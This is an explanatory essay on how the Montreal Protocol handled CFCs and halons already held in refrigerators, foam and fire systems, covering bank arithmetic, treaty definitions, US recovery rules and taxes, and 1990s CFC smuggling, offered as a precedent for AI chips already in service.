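# How the Montreal Protocol treated ozone-depleting substances already in equipment, and what that implies for AI chips already in service

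## What a bank is: CFCs, halons and the equipment that holds them

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the international treaty that ended most production of the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields people and crops from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987. According to *Success in the making* (2012), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), 197 parties had ratified it by 2011 and had together cut their consumption of these ozone-depleting substances (ODS) by about 98 per cent.

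The Montreal Protocol limited the new supply of ozone-depleting chemicals. Refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and fire extinguishers that already contained them stayed in place, and owners could keep repairing and refilling this equipment. Specialists call the quantity of chemicals inside it a bank, and the banks became a major source of emissions after production stopped. A government that limited the production or sale of new AI chips would face a similar choice about the chips already running in data centres, so the history of the banks is a possible precedent.

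### The gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that barely react with anything near the ground, which is much of the reason manufacturers liked them. Almost all refrigeration and air conditioning once used them, and they also went into spray cans, plastic foams and fluids for cleaning metal and electronics, according to *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, a 2022 explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

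Two CFCs matter most for banks. CFC-12 was a refrigerant, the fluid that evaporates and condenses inside a cooling circuit to carry heat out of a cabinet or a room. CFC-11 was mainly a blowing agent, the gas that makes the bubbles in plastic foam. In *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) estimate that nearly all the CFC left in cooling systems is CFC-12, and that the great majority of the CFC left in closed-cell foam is CFC-11. Closed-cell foam is the rigid kind that insulates walls and refrigerator cabinets. Its bubbles are sealed, so the gas escapes very slowly.

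Halons are bromine-containing chemicals developed to put out fires. They protected large computer installations, military hardware and aircraft engines. Halon-1301 was used mostly in fixed systems that flood a space, and halon-1211 mostly in portable extinguishers.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) served as replacements. HCFCs still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. The main one, HCFC-22, had been used to cool homes since the 1940s, and its use expanded in the 1990s as CFCs were phased out. HFCs contain neither chlorine nor bromine and do not deplete the ozone layer, though many of them are strong greenhouse gases.

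NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* explains how gas leaking from a refrigerator damages ozone tens of kilometres up. The gas accumulates in the lower atmosphere because it hardly reacts there and rain does not wash it out. Air movements slowly carry it up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and turns their chlorine or bromine into reactive forms. These attack ozone in catalytic cycles that leave the chlorine atom intact, so a single atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules. The damage ends when air carrying the chlorine sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Bromine is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom, so a small tonnage of halon can destroy a lot of ozone.

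All of this is slow, and so is the ozone layer's recovery. An unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. Scientists at NOAA and NASA still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

Studies of banks often use two measures to compare gases. *Ozone depletion potential* (ODP) is the ozone loss that a given mass of a gas causes, relative to the same mass of CFC-11. *Global warming potential* (GWP) is the warming that a tonne of a gas causes over a fixed period, usually 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Multiplying tonnes of gas by GWP gives tonnes of CO2-equivalent. CFC-12 has a GWP of 12,500, so a refrigerator that contains 100 grams of it holds 1.25 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

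| Substance | Main place in equipment | Lifetime in the air (years) | ODP | GWP (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Closed-cell insulating foam | 52 | 1 | 6,410 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators and air conditioners | 102 | 0.75 | 12,500 |
| Halon-1301 | Fixed fire systems | 72 | 17 | 7,430 |
| Halon-1211 | Portable extinguishers | 16 | 7.1 | 1,990 |
| HCFC-22 | Home air conditioners | 12 | 0.038 | 1,910 |
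| HFC-134a | Cooling equipment | 14 | 0 | 1,470 |

The lifetimes, ODPs and GWPs here are NOAA's 2022 values, and other documents use different ones. The annexes to *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) list the treaty's own ODPs, including 1.0 for CFC-12 and 10 for halon-1301.

GWPs have also changed. The IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005), a joint report of the UN's climate science panel and the treaty's technical panel, used 4,680 for CFC-11. A bank of one million tonnes of CFC-11 comes to 4.7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent on the 2005 value and 6.4 billion on the 2022 value. Anyone comparing bank figures from different decades has to check which GWPs they use. The 2005 totals also leave out halons, because the cooling halons cause by destroying ozone far exceeds their direct warming.

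### Uses that release the gas and uses that hold it

The effect of a production ban on emissions depends heavily on how the chemical was used. A spray can releases its propellant within months of sale, and a solvent evaporates as it cleans. In the 1970s most CFC emissions followed production almost immediately, because most of the output went into sprays, solvents and spray foam. As those uses shrank, a growing share went into equipment designed to keep the gas in. Lickley and colleagues estimate that up to 90 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made in the 1990s went into banks. CFC-113, used largely as a solvent, built up almost no bank.

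Cooling equipment typically runs for 8 to 20 years or more, according to *Introduction to Life-Cycle Refrigerant Management* (2024), a briefing note for a workshop under the treaty. Badly fitted or poorly maintained systems leak refrigerant during that time, and some technicians vent what remains before recharging them. At the end of the equipment's life, the remaining refrigerant commonly goes into the air. Foam leaks little while the building or appliance is in use and loses most of its gas at demolition or disposal. A halon cylinder holds its charge until someone tests the system or there is a fire.

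The standard definition of a bank, from the IPCC, is the "total amount of substances contained in existing equipment, chemical stockpiles, foams and other products" that is "not yet released to the atmosphere". It includes the gas in a cylinder on a warehouse shelf, in a working air conditioner, and in a refrigerator, whether the refrigerator is in a kitchen or a landfill.

That broad definition includes gas that is hard to collect. The Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance's *Guideline to Conduct an Inventory of Used or Unwanted Controlled Substances*, a manual for governments, keeps the 2005 definition but counts only "reachable" banks. It leaves out landfilled products and advises countries to concentrate on foam in appliances, because recovering gas from foam in buildings is technically hard and expensive. It also treats medical inhalers and solvents as usually forming no bank, since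 using them releases the substance.

### Two equations

The arithmetic of a bank is that of a leaky tank with a tap running into it. Lickley and colleagues write it, for each year *t*, as

$$\text{Bank}_t = (1-\text{DE}_t)\times \text{Prod}_t + (1-\text{RF}_t)\times \text{Bank}_{t-1}$$

$$\text{Emissions}_t = \text{RF}_t\times \text{Bank}_{t-1} + \text{DE}_t\times \text{Prod}_t$$

Prod is the quantity that factories made during the year. DE, the direct emission share, is the fraction of that production that escapes in the same year, through leaks at the plant or uses such as sprays. RF, the release fraction, is the share of last year's bank that escapes this year, averaged over every kind of equipment that holds the gas.

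The first equation adds what remains of this year's production to what remains of last year's bank, and the second adds the losses from both. As a check, the two sum to production plus last year's bank, because every tonne is either still in the bank or in the air. The equations omit gas that is collected and destroyed, which would have to be subtracted from the bank as a third quantity. Moving refrigerant from one machine to another doesn't change the size of the bank, except for what escapes on the way.

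For a spray can, DE is close to 1 and the bank is close to zero, so stopping production stops emissions almost at once. For foam, DE is small, and when Prod falls to zero, the second equation reduces to the release fraction times the bank.

Suppose production stops with 1,000 kilotonnes banked and a release fraction of 3 per cent a year. In the first year 30 kilotonnes escape, leaving 970. In the second year 3 per cent of 970 escapes, or 29.1 kilotonnes. After *n* years the bank is 1,000 × 0.97ⁿ kilotonnes, and it halves in about 23 years.

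The 3 per cent is a round number, but it is close to what the IPCC expected of foam. Its 2005 projection had the CFC bank in foams shrinking from 10 to 7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent between 2002 and 2015, which works out at a little under 3 per cent a year. Over the same years the CFC bank in refrigeration and air conditioning was to fall from about 6 to 1, or roughly 13 per cent a year. (Recovery and destruction account for a small part of that second figure, so the release fraction alone is somewhat lower.) Running the same 1,000 kilotonnes through both rates shows how much the type of equipment matters:

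| Years after production stops | Bank left at 3% a year (kt) | Released that year (kt) | Bank left at 13% a year (kt) | Released that year (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 30 | 870 | 130 |
| 10 | 737 | 23 | 248 | 37 |
| 23 | 496 | 15 | 41 | 6 |
| 50 | 218 | 7 | 1 | 0.1 |

The cooling bank halves in about five years, so most of the gas is gone within a decade or so and any recovery scheme has to work quickly. There is far more time to recover the gas in the foam bank, but it is much harder to get at.

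A constant release fraction is a simplification. The IPCC expected the largest part of foam emissions to come after 2015, when old buildings are demolished and old appliances scrapped, so the true curve for foam should start lower than the table suggests and rise later. The equations allow for this by letting RF change from year to year, but that requires knowing its value for each year. Small errors in those values compound over decades, which is one reason estimates of the banks that exist today vary so widely. The *Introduction to Life-Cycle Refrigerant Management* cites a range of 16 to 24 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

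### The treaty's bodies and its dates

The Meeting of the Parties, an annual conference, adopts the treaty's decisions, and an Open-ended Working Group prepares them between conferences. The Ozone Secretariat does the paperwork. Before the October 2016 conference in Kigali, Rwanda, the Secretariat merged four proposals for cutting HFCs into one document, *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016), which followed the treaty text article by article. The conference adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the treaty.

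The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which wrote the 2005 report with the IPCC, provides technical advice. Each year it evaluates requests for essential-use exemptions, which let a country go on producing a phased-out substance where no acceptable alternative exists. Developed countries finance the Multilateral Fund, which pays for much of the transition in developing countries. The Fund's Executive Committee decides what to fund, which in recent years has included national inventories of banks.

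The treaty divides its parties into two groups. Article 5 parties, mainly developing countries, are named after the article that gives them later deadlines, and they can draw on the Multilateral Fund. All others are non-Article 5 parties. The deadlines apply to both production and consumption. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

| Substance | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
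|---|---|---|
| Halons | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| CFCs | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The halon and CFC dates come from *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table by SARDC, a Southern African research centre. The HCFC dates come from the Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance. For CFCs in Article 5 countries, *Recovery and Destruction of ODS Banks*, a paper by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, gives the exact day as 1 January 2010. HFCs have no end date, because the Kigali Amendment only phases them down.

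Factories in developing countries could therefore lawfully make CFCs for 14 years after factories in developed countries had to stop, and halons for 16. Cooling equipment made in the last of those years can run well into the 2020s, and the Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance notes that some household refrigerators now reaching the end of their lives still contain CFCs.

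## 1985–1992: The treaty controls production and trade, not equipment in use

The treaty's phase-out dates bind governments and cover only production and bulk trade. The owner of a CFC refrigerator never had a deadline for giving it up. The treaty has no clause permitting owners to keep such equipment, and needed none, because all its limits apply to "controlled substances", a term the negotiators defined to exclude the gas inside a machine.

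### From uses to supply

The earliest proposals would have restricted how CFCs were used. Gehring (1994), in *Dynamic International Regimes*, recounts how Sweden presented a one-page draft on behalf of three Nordic countries in April 1983. Under the draft, governments would have ended the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosol cans, except for essential uses, and limited and reduced CFC use in foam, refrigeration and solvents as far as the best available technology allowed.

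The second part had little support. New Zealand accepted the aerosol ban but knew of no practicable technology, "existing or foreseeable", for limiting emissions from plastic foam or refrigeration. Canada thought controls beyond aerosols were premature. The United States, which came to support a binding agreement that year, did not yet want international controls on the other uses. By October 1983 the Nordic countries had reduced this part of the draft to a promise to "endeavour" to keep growth in other uses from cancelling the cuts in aerosols.

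In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical. They also resolved to keep negotiating a protocol that would control "global production, emissions and use of CFCs". By 1987 the argument had narrowed to supply. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Robert Reinstein, the chief US negotiator for the article on controls, recalls that the United States wanted to cap each country's net consumption, while the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted to cap only production. The Community exported about 40 per cent of its output, so under a production cap it could have kept its home market supplied by cutting exports, leaving other countries with the shortage.

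Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out over dinner that the treaty could cap both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

Both formulas measure supply, not emissions, though Reinstein calls this a dispute over how to define emissions. Supply is a good proxy for emissions from spray cans, the main target of the first drafts, but a poor one for emissions from refrigerators and foam. In the two equations given earlier, the negotiators capped Prod but not the release fraction or the bank.

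### The three definitions

UNEP's *Article 1*, in its 1987 wording, defines a controlled substance as any chemical on the treaty's list, whether pure or in a mixture. The definition excludes chemicals inside a "manufactured product", unless that product is a container used only to store or transport them. CFC-12 is therefore a controlled substance when it is in a storage cylinder but not when it is in a refrigerator's pipes.

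The definition of production builds on this one:

$$\text{Production} = \text{amount made} - \text{amount destroyed} - \text{amount used as feedstock}$$

Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Imports and exports include only the controlled substances themselves, so a refrigerator full of CFC-12 can cross a border without counting as either. Destroyed substances are deducted from production only if they were destroyed with a technology that the parties have approved, and they approved their list in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/11*. The 1987 text had no deduction for feedstock, which is a chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another one. The parties added one in 1989 through UNEP's *Decision I/12B*, where they also agreed that recycled or recovered material does not count as produced. Both points are now in the treaty, in the amended version of UNEP's *Article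 1*.

To work out its position under the treaty, a government multiplies the tonnage of each substance by its ozone depletion potential and adds up the results within each group of substances, following UNEP's *Article 3*. The treaty assigns CFC-12 a potential of 1, so its tonnage stays the same. CFCs and halons are in separate groups, so a country can't offset extra halon with a deeper cut in CFCs.

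Gas inside products needs no exemption, because the treaty's definition of a controlled substance leaves it out. A government that wants an essential-use exemption has to request it for a stated use and quantity, and the parties can refuse. For gas inside products, governments don't have to apply, and there is no limit on the quantity and no expiry date. The definition covers all equipment, so a car air conditioner is treated the same as an aircraft's fire system. Because the treaty's accounts also leave this gas out, governments could comply in full without knowing how much of it their country held. To control equipment, the parties would have had to amend the definition or write a separate duty for owners.

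A government can still regulate equipment under its own law. UNEP OzonAction, the UN programme that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, explains in a customs leaflet that the treaty does not control HCFCs inside products or equipment, but that national legislation may.

### Bulk chemical or product

The phrase "manufactured product" was vague. A halon cylinder mounted on the wall of a computer room looks much like the cylinder a technician brings to refill it, and an industrial cooling plant isn't obviously a product. The parties addressed this at their first meeting, in 1989. UNEP's *Decision I/12A* classifies containers by their purpose. If someone has to transfer the chemical into another vessel or machine before it can be used, the container is only for storage or transport, and the treaty controls its contents. If releasing the chemical is itself the intended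 use, the container belongs to a "use system" and the treaty doesn't control its contents.

Under this test, the controls do not cover aerosol cans or fire extinguishers, including the large fixed systems that flood a room. The parties also listed refrigerators, refrigerating plants, air-conditioning plants, heat pumps and foams as use systems. They rejected size and refillability as criteria. Their examples of bulk containers range from a 0.4-kilogram cylinder to tanks on ships, so a small can of refrigerant for topping up a machine counts as a bulk container, but a cooling plant that holds tonnes of the same refrigerant does not.

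Gas stops being a controlled substance when a factory pumps it into a refrigerator, and becomes one again when a technician draws it out into a cylinder.

### One tonne of CFC-12

Suppose country A makes 1,000 kilograms of CFC-12, which ends up in 10,000 refrigerators in country B, at 100 grams each. Both countries are developed parties to the treaty and have an allowance for new CFCs throughout. The gas can reach B by two routes. The table shows what each event adds to each country's account, in kilograms.

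| Event | A's production | A's consumption | B's production | B's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory in A makes 1,000 kg | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| *Bulk route:* A ships it to B in cylinders | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| *Bulk route:* B fills 10,000 refrigerators with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Product route:* A fills the refrigerators and ships them to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 kg leaks from the refrigerators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
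| B buys 200 kg of new CFC-12 from A to refill them | +200 | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| Technicians in B recover 500 kg at scrapping; 500 kg escapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They clean the 500 kg and reuse it in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Or* B destroys the 500 kg by an approved method | 0 | 0 | −500 | −500 |

B ends up with the same refrigerators either way, but the first tonne counts toward B's consumption if it is shipped in bulk and toward A's if it is shipped inside the refrigerators. A country that imported all its refrigerators ready-filled would have zero consumption and a growing bank. This mattered for developing countries, whose grace period depended on keeping consumption per person below a threshold.

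The accounts don't include the leak or the 500 kilograms lost at the scrapyard. The leak affects them only if someone buys new gas to replace what escaped, and not if the owner uses recycled gas or lets the machine stop working.

Destruction is the only event late in the gas's life that changes an account, and it counts as a credit. As the definition is worded, B can now buy another 500 kilograms of new gas without exceeding its limit.

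Over a long enough period, consumption in the accounts matches emissions, because gas that nobody destroys eventually escapes. If B destroys the recovered gas, the two countries' consumption adds up to 700 kilograms, which is the amount that has gone into the air. But the accounts record the gas in the year of purchase, perhaps 20 years before it reaches the atmosphere. For the same reason, a cylinder that B buys the year before its deadline and leaves in a warehouse adds nothing to B's account when somebody opens it later.

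B could also sell the recovered 500 kilograms abroad in cylinders. UNEP's *Decision I/12H* of 1989 treated used gas in bulk like new gas, so the sale would have taken 500 kilograms off B's consumption and added them to the buyer's. The parties reversed this in 1992 with UNEP's *Decision IV/24*, which leaves trade in used and recycled substances out of both countries' consumption, provided that governments report it. The decision does not explain the change. A likely reason is that used gas had taken up as much of the buyer's allowance as new gas, so importers had no reason to prefer it.

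The 1992 decision also defined three terms that later rules use. Recovery is collecting and storing a substance from equipment, during servicing or before disposal. Recycling is reusing the recovered substance after basic cleaning such as filtering and drying, often on site. Reclamation is reprocessing it to a specified standard, for instance by distillation, usually at a central plant.

Reclaimed and new substances are chemically identical, so the exclusion for used substances depends on honest record-keeping. In 1994 the parties restated, in UNEP's *Decision VI/19*, that only used substances qualify and that a country must report the trade to get the exclusion.

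### Products from countries outside the treaty

The treaty does cover equipment in its rules on trade with countries that had not joined. In Montreal, Reinstein argued for restrictions on the chemicals, on products containing them, and on products made with them but not containing them, chiefly electronics washed in CFC solvent. His reasons were commercial. The substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, so a refrigerator without CFCs needed thicker walls. A manufacturer in a country outside the treaty could have kept the old design and taken over the American market. He was thinking of South Korea, which had stayed away from the negotiations.

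The 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4* covers all three, but its requirements get weaker from the first to the third. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. For products containing the chemicals, they had three years to draw up a list and another year to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. For goods made with the chemicals, they only had to determine within five years whether a ban was feasible. In 1993 they concluded, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that it was not feasible "at this stage".

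The product list, UNEP's *Annex D* (1991), covers vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (partly made plastics for foam). It does not include fixed halon systems. A note excludes personal and household effects, so a family moving abroad could take its refrigerator.

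A party could avoid that part of the ban by objecting to the list, as Singapore did. According to the British government's printing of the annex to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the list took effect for all other parties on 27 May 1992, while Singapore accepted only the aerosols and the cooling equipment other than household refrigerators and freezers.

Article 4 restricted trade only between parties and non-parties. The treaty let parties trade CFC refrigerators freely with each other, and Article 4 did not apply to machines already installed. Once every country had joined, there were no non-parties whose CFC refrigerators could be banned. Reinstein recalls that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, although the product bans were formally due in May 1993. He saw the restrictions as a signal that countries would not benefit from staying out,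 and he says they had that effect.

### Why the limits sit at the factory

The dispute over exports is the best-documented reason for the formula's design. It explains why the treaty counts both production and consumption, but not why both measures leave out equipment.

The closest thing to direct evidence on that point is from 1983, when New Zealand replied that nobody had a practicable way to limit emissions from foam or refrigeration. The reply came from one small country and concerned an earlier draft. But the Nordic draft had covered refrigeration, and the duty was narrowed after several governments objected.

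Opponents also cited a lack of substitutes as an argument against controls of any kind. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, told a Senate committee that Japan, the Soviet Union and powerful European governments had called the alternatives nonexistent, too costly or unfeasible. Benedick (2005) wrote that billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs in making and using CFCs and halons were at stake. These concerns explain why the first cuts were partial, but they are weaker evidence about the treatment of machines that people had already bought.

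The evidence that negotiators meant to protect owners' investments is stronger for 1992 than for 1987. According to Reinstein, American carmakers worried about air conditioning in 1987, and the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to keep halons for military use. When he negotiated the phase-out of HCFCs in 1992, the deal included a gradual end to servicing existing equipment, and the negotiators worked out with industry how to "take care of existing equipment". So by 1992 the lenient treatment of owners was a deliberate bargain. It is fairly safe to infer that it was equally deliberate in 1987, because the trade article agreed that year required the parties to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and the negotiators can hardly have overlooked that refrigerators contain CFCs.

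Two further reasons seem the most natural today, but both are inferred. One is that there were few producers to supervise. In the early 1980s UNEP's secretariat believed that 27 countries made CFCs and that seven of them were net exporters, far fewer than the number of people who owned a refrigerator. But Gehring concludes from the same count that an agreement could no longer be confined to the European Community and the United States, so the negotiators may have thought 27 was a lot.

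The other is that governments could check the data. Factory output and customs records are enough to calculate the quantities the treaty limits, whereas a limit on leaks would have needed measurements that nobody was taking. Production data were also poor at the start of the negotiations, existing only for CFC-11 and CFC-12, but governments could begin to collect the rest, which they probably could not have done for leaks.

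### No duty to collect or destroy

One objection is that the treaty made no one responsible for the gas in equipment. In UNEP's *Decision I/12G* of 1989, the parties had stated that the treaty's purpose was to reduce significantly the "production and use" of CFCs and halons. Yet an owner could run a CFC machine until it wore out and then vent the remaining gas without putting any government in breach.

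In 1992, in Decision IV/24, the parties urged each other to take "all practicable measures" against releases, including recovering gas during servicing and before disposal. Their examples were commercial and industrial cooling equipment, mobile cooling equipment, fire protection systems and solvent cleaning machines. They did not list household refrigerators or insulating foam, which held much of the gas. They urged the destruction of unneeded substances only where it was "economically feasible and environmentally appropriate", and set no quantity or date.

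The treaty's accounting favoured collecting used gas, because recovered gas did not count towards a country's cap. As new gas became scarce, used gas should therefore have become worth collecting. This incentive lasts only as long as other machines need refilling, and it never applied to the foam in wall panels, which is not refilled. Reuse also only postpones the release unless someone eventually destroys the gas. Binding duties to recover refrigerant came from the national servicing rules that governments wrote from 1990 onwards.

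The parties also urged exporters not to flood developing countries with cheap recycled CFCs, which might create new uses for them, but also not to leave industries there short. Nobody had yet worked out how continued use of recycled substances would affect the ozone layer. In the same decision that excluded used gas from the treaty's accounting, the parties asked their scientists to study this by the end of March 1994.

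## 1990–2015: Servicing old cooling equipment after production ends

The Montreal Protocol let owners keep their cooling systems, but its limits on new CFCs affected them once a system leaked and needed more gas. From 1996, factories in developed countries could no longer make CFCs to refill these systems.

The United States let owners refill CFC equipment for as long as they could find the gas, but it required technicians to recover the gas and taxed new supplies. The European Union instead set a date after which nobody could put any CFC, new or used, into a cooling system.

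### Where the gas for refills came from

Some companies bought CFCs before production ended and stored them. The treaty counts gas when a factory makes it or when it crosses a border, not when someone sells or uses it, so dealers could sell cylinders filled before the deadline without breaching the treaty. In *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an article from the US tax authority, Boroshok cites an estimate that American companies had stockpiled 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs (41,000 to 68,000 tonnes) for servicing air conditioners in vehicles and buildings. Chemical, car and packaging manufacturers held about 90 per cent of this and had already committed it to large customers on long-term contracts, so smaller companies competed for the rest.

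Technicians could also draw gas out of scrapped machines, clean it and put it into machines that were still running. Or the owner could pay for a retrofit, which means converting the machine to another refrigerant. In January 1997 the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, reported the US Justice Department's figure for converting a car: as much as $300. (Freon is a trade name for CFC refrigerant.)

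Factories were also still making new CFCs for developing countries. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), China raised its CFC output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. European producers could exceed their own limits to supply the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. Some of this gas was diverted to refill cars in Florida.

Most American owners stayed with CFCs. By the end of 1995 they had replaced about 26 per cent of CFC chillers, the large machines that cool whole buildings. Boroshok reports that only 5,000 of the roughly 90 million cars on the road had had their CFC-12 systems replaced. She expected garages to keep using CFCs because an old car needs so little. The retail prices she gives, $28 to $40 a pound, support this. At those prices $300 bought about 8 to 11 pounds, more than a car's air conditioner holds, so one refill was much cheaper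 than a conversion.

### The United States: recover the gas and tax the new supply

In 1990 Congress added servicing rules to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. From 1 January 1992, Section 609 required anyone who serviced vehicle air conditioners for payment to have training, a certificate and approved equipment for recycling the refrigerant. Garages that had done fewer than 100 such jobs in 1990 got an extra year. From November 1992, shops could sell refrigerant in containers of under 20 pounds only to people who met these requirements, so car owners could no longer lawfully buy small cans to top up their own air conditioners.

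Section 608 covers other cooling equipment. From 1 July 1992 it was illegal to knowingly vent refrigerant while servicing or disposing of a machine, except for small losses during a genuine attempt to capture it. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added rules that required technicians to pass a test and owners of systems holding more than 50 pounds of refrigerant to repair leaks above a set rate. The threshold was 15 per cent of the charge a year for air conditioning and 35 per cent for commercial and industrial refrigeration, so a supermarket could lose a third of its refrigerant every year without having to repair the leak.

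The excise tax began on 1 January 1990. Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, explains how the tax authority calculated it:

$$\text{Tax per pound} = \text{base rate} \times \text{ozone-depletion factor}$$

CFC-12 has a factor of 1, so it was taxed at the full base rate. The manufacturer or importer owed the tax when it first sold or used the chemical. Gas recovered in the United States for recycling was exempt because Congress did not want to tax the same pound of gas more than once. HCFCs were also exempt.

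Importers paid tax on products according to the weight of the chemical inside them or used to make them. The tax therefore covered more than the treaty's accounts, which leave out gas inside products.

### Taxing stocks already held

Tax rates rose almost every year, so a wholesaler could have saved money by stocking up in December. Congress prevented this with a floor stocks tax on inventories held on 1 January, equal to the difference between the new rate and the old one.

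Suppose a wholesaler bought 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 in December 1994. The price included that year's tax of $4.35 a pound. On 1 January 1995 the rate went up to $5.35, so the wholesaler owed another $10,000 by the end of June. The total tax was the same as if the wholesaler had waited until January to buy.

| Year | Base tax per pound | Added tax on stocks held on 1 January | CFC-12 prices per pound |
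|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | $1.37 | About $0.70 before tax |
| 1991 | $1.37 | none | |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $0.30 | |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $1.68 | |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $1.00 | |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $1.00 | About $8.30, tax included, in 30-pound cylinders |
| 1996 | $5.80 | $0.45 | $28 to $40 retail |
| 1997 | $6.25 | $0.45 | $13 to $20 on the black market |

The tax rates up to 1995 come from Boroshok's two articles and from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), an American research group. The later rates follow from the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 4681*, which sets the tax at $5.35 plus 45 cents for each year after 1995. The 1990 price is inferred from ILSR's remark that the tax was about twice the product's price at the time.

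The prices are not directly comparable because they mix bulk, retail and illegal sales. Part of the jump between 1995 and 1996 may only reflect the difference between buying a 30-pound cylinder and paying a garage's retail price. But CFC-12 cost about $2 a pound with tax in 1990, and no plausible markup accounts for the whole increase since then.

The floor stocks tax raised $47.8 million in 1993, $53.4 million in 1994 and $55.8 million in 1995, from about 1,000 businesses each year. It didn't discourage stockpiling. Taxed inventories grew by 35 per cent during 1993, to 58.1 million pounds, and reached 62.3 million pounds by January 1995. The tax removed the profit from buying ahead of a tax rise, but companies could still profit from scarcity. They expected the gas to be worth far more once production stopped, so they were willing to pay a dollar a pound in tax to hold it.

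The tax also did not cover chemicals already in equipment. The tax authority's notice, published by Tax Notes, applied it to chemicals that someone other than the manufacturer or importer held "for sale or for use in further manufacture". On that wording, the owner of an office block owed nothing on the gas in its chiller or on spare cylinders kept for that chiller. In 1993, holders of less than 400 pounds were also exempt, which spared most small garages.

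Economists disagreed about whether the main tax cut the use of CFCs further than the treaty required. Some thought it did, by making CFCs expensive. Others thought the production limits would have driven prices up anyway, and the tax only moved the extra profit from the chemical companies to the Treasury. Taxed sales and use of all the chemicals fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995, but this can't settle the question because the tax and the production limits both tightened in those years. If the limits held output down, the second view is right. The best sign that they were not always binding is that DuPont, the largest American producer, chose not to make its full allowance for 1995, which it blamed on smugglers pushing prices down.

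### New gas with a recycled label

The tax and the shortage made smuggling very profitable. In January 1997 the Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico, where factories could still make them legally, and $13 to $20 on the American black market. Smugglers avoided both the tax, by then $6.25 a pound, and the price of a production allowance.

Much of the early smuggling went through Miami. CFCs bound for another country could pass through an American port untaxed, so smugglers declared their cylinders as transit cargo. Inter Press Service reported that cylinders arrived in Miami tagged for rail transport to New York and export from there, but many went to local warehouses for sale in the United States. By 1995, according to EIA, CFCs were second only to cocaine among the contraband entering the port of Miami.

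Smugglers also exploited the treaty's rule on used gas. After the parties excluded used substances from the treaty's calculation of consumption in 1992, the United States lifted its import quota on used CFCs from 1 January 1994. Importers then avoided the quota by labelling new CFCs as used, and some contaminated the gas slightly so that it would pass a test. Imported used CFCs were still legally subject to the tax, since the recycling exemption covered only gas recovered inside the United States, but false declarations made the tax easier to evade too. The EPA responded by requiring importers to petition for each shipment and document where the used gas came from.

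The same paperwork also caused trouble for recyclers who said they had followed the rules. The president of a California recycling company was among the people indicted in January 1997. Prosecutors accused him of illegally importing 28 one-ton containers of used refrigerant. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had met every guideline and that the EPA had failed to answer his petitions within the required 15 days. Whatever the merits of his case, a rule that depends on a gas's history is hard to apply, because no laboratory can reliably tell clean used CFC-12 from new.

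### Seizures, prosecutions and guesses

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*, a notice from January 1995, the department announced what it believed to be the first CFC-smuggling indictment under the Clean Air Act. It accused two people of bringing in 100 tons of CFC-12. Larger cases followed:

- In August 1995 a court in Florida convicted a woman on 34 counts of filing false customs papers. They made almost 4,000 tons of CFCs, worth $52 million at retail, appear to have left the country.
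- In July 1996 a Miami man pleaded guilty to conspiracy over 285 tons, as Zagaris (1996) reports in *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs*. He had imported CFC-12 without allowances and evaded the excise tax.
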